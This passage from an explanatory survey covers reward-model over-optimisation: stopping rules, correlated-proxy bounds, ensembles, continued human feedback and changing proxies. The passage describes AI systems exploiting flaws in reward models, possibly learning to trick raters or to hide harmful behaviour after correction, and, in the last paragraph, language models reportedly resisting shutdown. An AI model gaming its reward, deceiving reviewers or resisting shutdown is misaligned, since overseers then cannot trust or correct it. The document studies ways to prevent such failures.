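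The theorem also establishes only that some suitable proxy exists, so a developer's own proxy may not be suitable. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraints reduce how much value an AI system can produce, and they consider how to reduce the risk without losing that value an open problem.

### Stopping before true value falls

Knowing why V starts to fall makes it easier to stop optimising at the right time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation. A policy can be described by a list of how often it performs each action in each situation, with less weight on later steps. This list is a point in a space with one dimension for every pair of situation and action. Average U and average V are both weighted sums of the numbers in the list, so each rises fastest in a particular direction, and the angle between the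 two directions measures how much U and V disagree. A policy can't perform every action all the time, so the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces.

Optimisation moves the point in whatever direction raises U fastest. Inside the solid, this is the direction of U itself, and V also rises if the angle between U and V is less than 90 degrees. When the point reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and moving in this new direction may lower V.

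Suppose the angle between U and V is 60 degrees. Inside the solid, each unit of movement raises U by 1 and V by 0.5. The point then meets a face where each unit of movement raises U by only 0.34. In a two-dimensional case, V rises by 0.98 per unit if the face slopes towards V, but falls by 0.64 if it slopes the other way. As optimisation continues, the point meets more faces and its path turns further from the direction of U. U therefore rises more slowly, and V becomes more likely to fall.

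This leads to a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle between U and V that the developer considers possible, and scale U so that one unit of movement in its own direction raises it by 1. The agent should stop when the gain in U per unit of movement drops below sin θ. If β is the angle between the path and the direction of U, the gain per unit is cos β, and the direction of V could be up to β + θ from the path. V is certain not to fall only if β + θ is at most 90 degrees, which means cos β is at least sin θ.

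In the example, the threshold is sin 60°, or 0.87, so the agent stops at the face, where the gain is only 0.34. If the developer knew that U and V were at most 10 degrees apart, the threshold would be 0.17, so the agent would continue and V would rise whichever way the face sloped.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random reward. V rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 trials. With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

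The rule gives up much of the possible gain because it guards against the worst V within the angle, even though most other possible Vs would still rise beyond the stopping point. In the four fifths of trials where V never fell, stopping early could only reduce the gain. The rule is therefore most useful when a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

Developers also need a reliable value for θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert evaluations. If the estimate is too small, the rule may allow as large a fall as unrestricted optimisation. Tracking how often a policy takes each action in each situation also takes a lot of computation in large environments, and for a language model the situations include every possible conversation.

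### Proxies that are reliable only in ordinary behaviour

Developers rarely know how well U and V agree across everything an agent could do. They are more likely to know that the two are correlated in ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) shows that this weaker knowledge still supports a guarantee if developers measure the distance from ordinary behaviour in the right way.

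Rescale U and V so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under ordinary behaviour, and let r be their correlation. U then equals rV + √(1 − r²) × W, where W is a part of the score that is uncorrelated with V. Measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each output, this takes the proportional change in its probability and squares it, then averages the results over ordinary behaviour. A change of this size can raise the average of W by at most √χ², however the optimiser chooses it. Therefore

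average V ≥ (1/r) × (average U − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

For a quantiliser, χ² is 1/q − 1. The table assumes a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed scores.

| q | Average U | Guaranteed average V | Average V if U and V are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 1.86 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

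The guarantee is strongest when the agent chooses from about the top fifth of ordinary actions. If it chooses from the top 1% (q = 0.01), the guarantee allows a result far below the ordinary average of 0, though the result could just as well be excellent. A developer who insists on a guarantee must therefore select only mildly, and may give up most of the possible gain.

A penalty based on chi-squared (χ²) divergence can rule out policies that a KL penalty would allow. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy that exploited errors above 1,000 once in every thousand outputs had a KL divergence of only 0.014 nats but a χ² divergence of about 4,700. Neither penalty helps if the ratings used to measure the correlation r are biased, since r would then measure agreement with the raters and not with V.

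### Using several value models

Developers can also make the scoring more cautious by training an ensemble of value models, scoring each option with all of them, and either using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. Steiner's rule for choosing a meal by its lowest rating works the same way. Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models help reduce over-optimisation.

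The model with familiar and unfamiliar actions shows why using the lowest of several scores should help. In that model, the errors in the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar actions and 4 for unfamiliar ones. The lowest of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value, so using it takes about 0.6 points off the score of a familiar action and 4.7 off that of an unfamiliar one. This makes an optimiser much less likely to choose unfamiliar actions, but it also lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions that are excellent.

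An ensemble gives much less protection if its members make the same mistakes. If they share half of the error variance, the deduction for unfamiliar actions falls to about 3.3 points. The error they share has a standard deviation of 2.8, and comparing the models cannot reveal it.

Adding more models doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose each model overrates one bad plan in a thousand, and all the models share a tenth of these errors. Two models will independently overrate the same plan only about once in a million bad plans, but the shared errors will still affect one in ten thousand, however many models the developers add. An optimiser that maximises the lowest score across the models will search for these plans.

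The 2025 experiments by Bukharin and colleagues and by Christian and colleagues suggest that real value models have both independent and shared errors. Since reward models inherit some preferences from the language models they start from, the members of an ensemble are likely to share more errors if they are all built from one language model than if they are built from several. All the members may also learn from the same annotators, and so pick up the same mistakes.

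Neth adds that even a large set of proxies can miss something important if nobody can measure it. In his example with happiness and beauty, ten measures of happiness would protect beauty no better than one.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a similarly cautious rule for a single proxy. They show that to maximise the lowest V compatible with an angle of θ, an agent should subtract a penalty from its score on U. The penalty is tan θ times the size of the part of its behaviour that U neither rewards nor penalises. The multiplier is only 0.18 for an angle of 10 degrees but 1.7 for 60 degrees, so an agent with a doubtful proxy faces a heavy penalty for doing anything the proxy doesn't clearly reward.

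### Correcting the value model during use

All these limits treat the value model, U, as fixed. Developers could instead keep collecting human ratings while the system trains, and repair U whenever the system exploits it. Researchers disagree about whether people can correct the errors as fast as the system exploits them.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the research organisation FAR AI, argues that limiting optimisation may not keep its benefits while avoiding the harm. Many safety proposals use a helper model, such as a reward model, to train the main system. The essay predicts that helpers will remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and notes that a system trained on a helper's scores earns more reward by exploiting these vulnerabilities. Human feedback during training would help, according to the essay, but the system might exploit the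 helper faster than people could correct it, or learn to trick the people as well.

Its main evidence that greater ability won't remove the problem comes from the board game Go. FAR AI's researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. This was striking because Go programs are built to withstand opponents. However, the opponent was trained specifically to beat KataGo, so the result shows that exploitable errors exist but doesn't show that ordinary training would find them.

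In an online discussion, one critic accepted that reward models have such errors but thought that continued feedback would deal with them:

1. The system discovers an error and produces replies that the reward model overrates.
2. People see some of these replies and give them low ratings.
3. Developers retrain the reward model on the new ratings, which removes that error.
4. The system may find another error, and the process repeats.

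On this view, the reward model only has to be accurate about what the system currently produces. A less robust reward model would need more human ratings, but training could still succeed.

A defender of the essay partly agreed, but thought the number of ratings needed could be enormous. If a reward model has a million errors and each rating corrects a thousand related ones, a thousand ratings are enough. If each rating corrects only one error, developers need a million, and might as well have people rate the system's outputs directly instead of using a reward model. Bukharin and colleagues' results support the critic on this point, since two rounds of retraining stopped their attack. But the defender noted that adversarial training has usually left models vulnerable to new attacks.

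The critic also pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback already works well commercially, and that larger models seem to need fewer ratings. The defender replied that this training mostly brings out abilities the language model already has. Teaching a system to outperform people might take far more training, and because developers dislike collecting fresh ratings, they would then rely on the reward model for longer between corrections.

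They also disagreed about the consequences. The critic expected exploited reward models to produce only poor results. The critic also thought these failures would appear early, because they don't require a clever system, so companies would have a commercial reason to fix them. The defender worried that once training had rewarded harmful behaviour, later corrections might teach the system to hide that behaviour rather than stop it.

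To avoid this, the defender suggested a slower procedure. Developers would train the system on the current reward model and ask people to rate the results. The developers would then restore the system to its state before that training and train it again with the corrected reward model. They would move on only once people approved of the results, so that the version they kept would never have been trained on the errors people had caught.

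Both the number of ratings and the quality of human judgement matter. If a fraction f of outputs exploit an error and a reviewer recognises a fraction d of those, the chance that n reviews reveal the problem is

1 − (1 − f × d)^n

| Outputs that exploit the error (f) | Exploits that reviewers recognise (d) | Chance of discovery in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | all | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 9.5% |
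| 1 in 100,000 | all | 1% |
| any | none | 0% |

The critic is right that continued feedback protects against common, obvious errors, such as replies without punctuation. It gives much less protection against rare errors, and none against errors that reviewers share. People also have to catch the problem before it does irreversible damage, which is easier in training than after a system starts acting in the world.

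Marklund and colleagues nevertheless see learning during use as a promising way to reduce risk without limiting what a system can do. People can give feedback as they watch the system act, the system can ask them about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn about their preferences from its surroundings. This reduces the need to write a safe proxy in advance, and their bound on the information required applies only to proxies fixed at the start. They haven't shown that learning during use avoids catastrophe, and leave this for future work.

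The stopping rule could help decide when to ask for new ratings. An agent could pause when the gain in U falls below sin θ, and resume once the ratings have reduced θ. In the earlier example, reducing θ from 60 to 10 degrees would let the agent continue safely past the face. Karwowski and colleagues have only done preliminary work on such methods.

### Changing the proxy or stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a way to change a proxy over time. Developers first calculate the sensitivity of each feature of the world, which is how much V changes per unit of resources spent on that feature. They then limit the proxy to the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity and hold everything else constant. The optimiser moves resources from the least sensitive features to the most sensitive ones, and the developers repeat the calculation.

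The website example shows how well this can work. The site began with scores of 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, where a low score means high sensitivity.

| Features in the proxy | V after optimisation |
|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 16.0 |
| Revenue and diversity | 18.95 |
| Engagement and well-being | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 20.0 |

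The site reaches the best possible result, whereas a fixed proxy of revenue and engagement eventually reduced V to about 14.1.

Neth objects that developers would have to measure all the features they left out for being too hard to measure. The second round, for instance, requires a score for well-being. Holding the other features constant is difficult for the same reason. Calculating sensitivities also requires knowing V, and developers who knew V would have little need for a proxy. Neth still accepts the broader lesson that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent it from failing.

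His own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less of developers, who need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. They build the best proxy they can and optimise it until V starts to fall, then stop, look for a better proxy, and begin again. The method may not reach the best possible outcome, and may not even improve on the starting point, since V could fall immediately.

In the example with happiness and beauty, perfect timing would make this almost as good as optimising V. Starting from 3 of each, V reaches 6.58 before beauty begins to fall, and the best possible value is 6.64. If people notice the decline only when beauty has fallen to 2, V is back at its starting value of 6, and if they notice only when beauty has fallen to 1, V is about 5.2.

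Neth thinks such delays are likely, because the effects of optimisation can take time to appear and people may be unable to measure what they are losing. People may also misjudge what caused a change in V. A natural disaster could lower V while the optimiser was helping, or unrelated good fortune could hide the damage the optimiser was doing. Institutions sometimes have legal or other reasons to keep pursuing a target after it has stopped being useful.

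An AI system must also allow people to stop it. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks it is easier to ensure that a system will let people switch it off than to build the best proxy for every state of the world.
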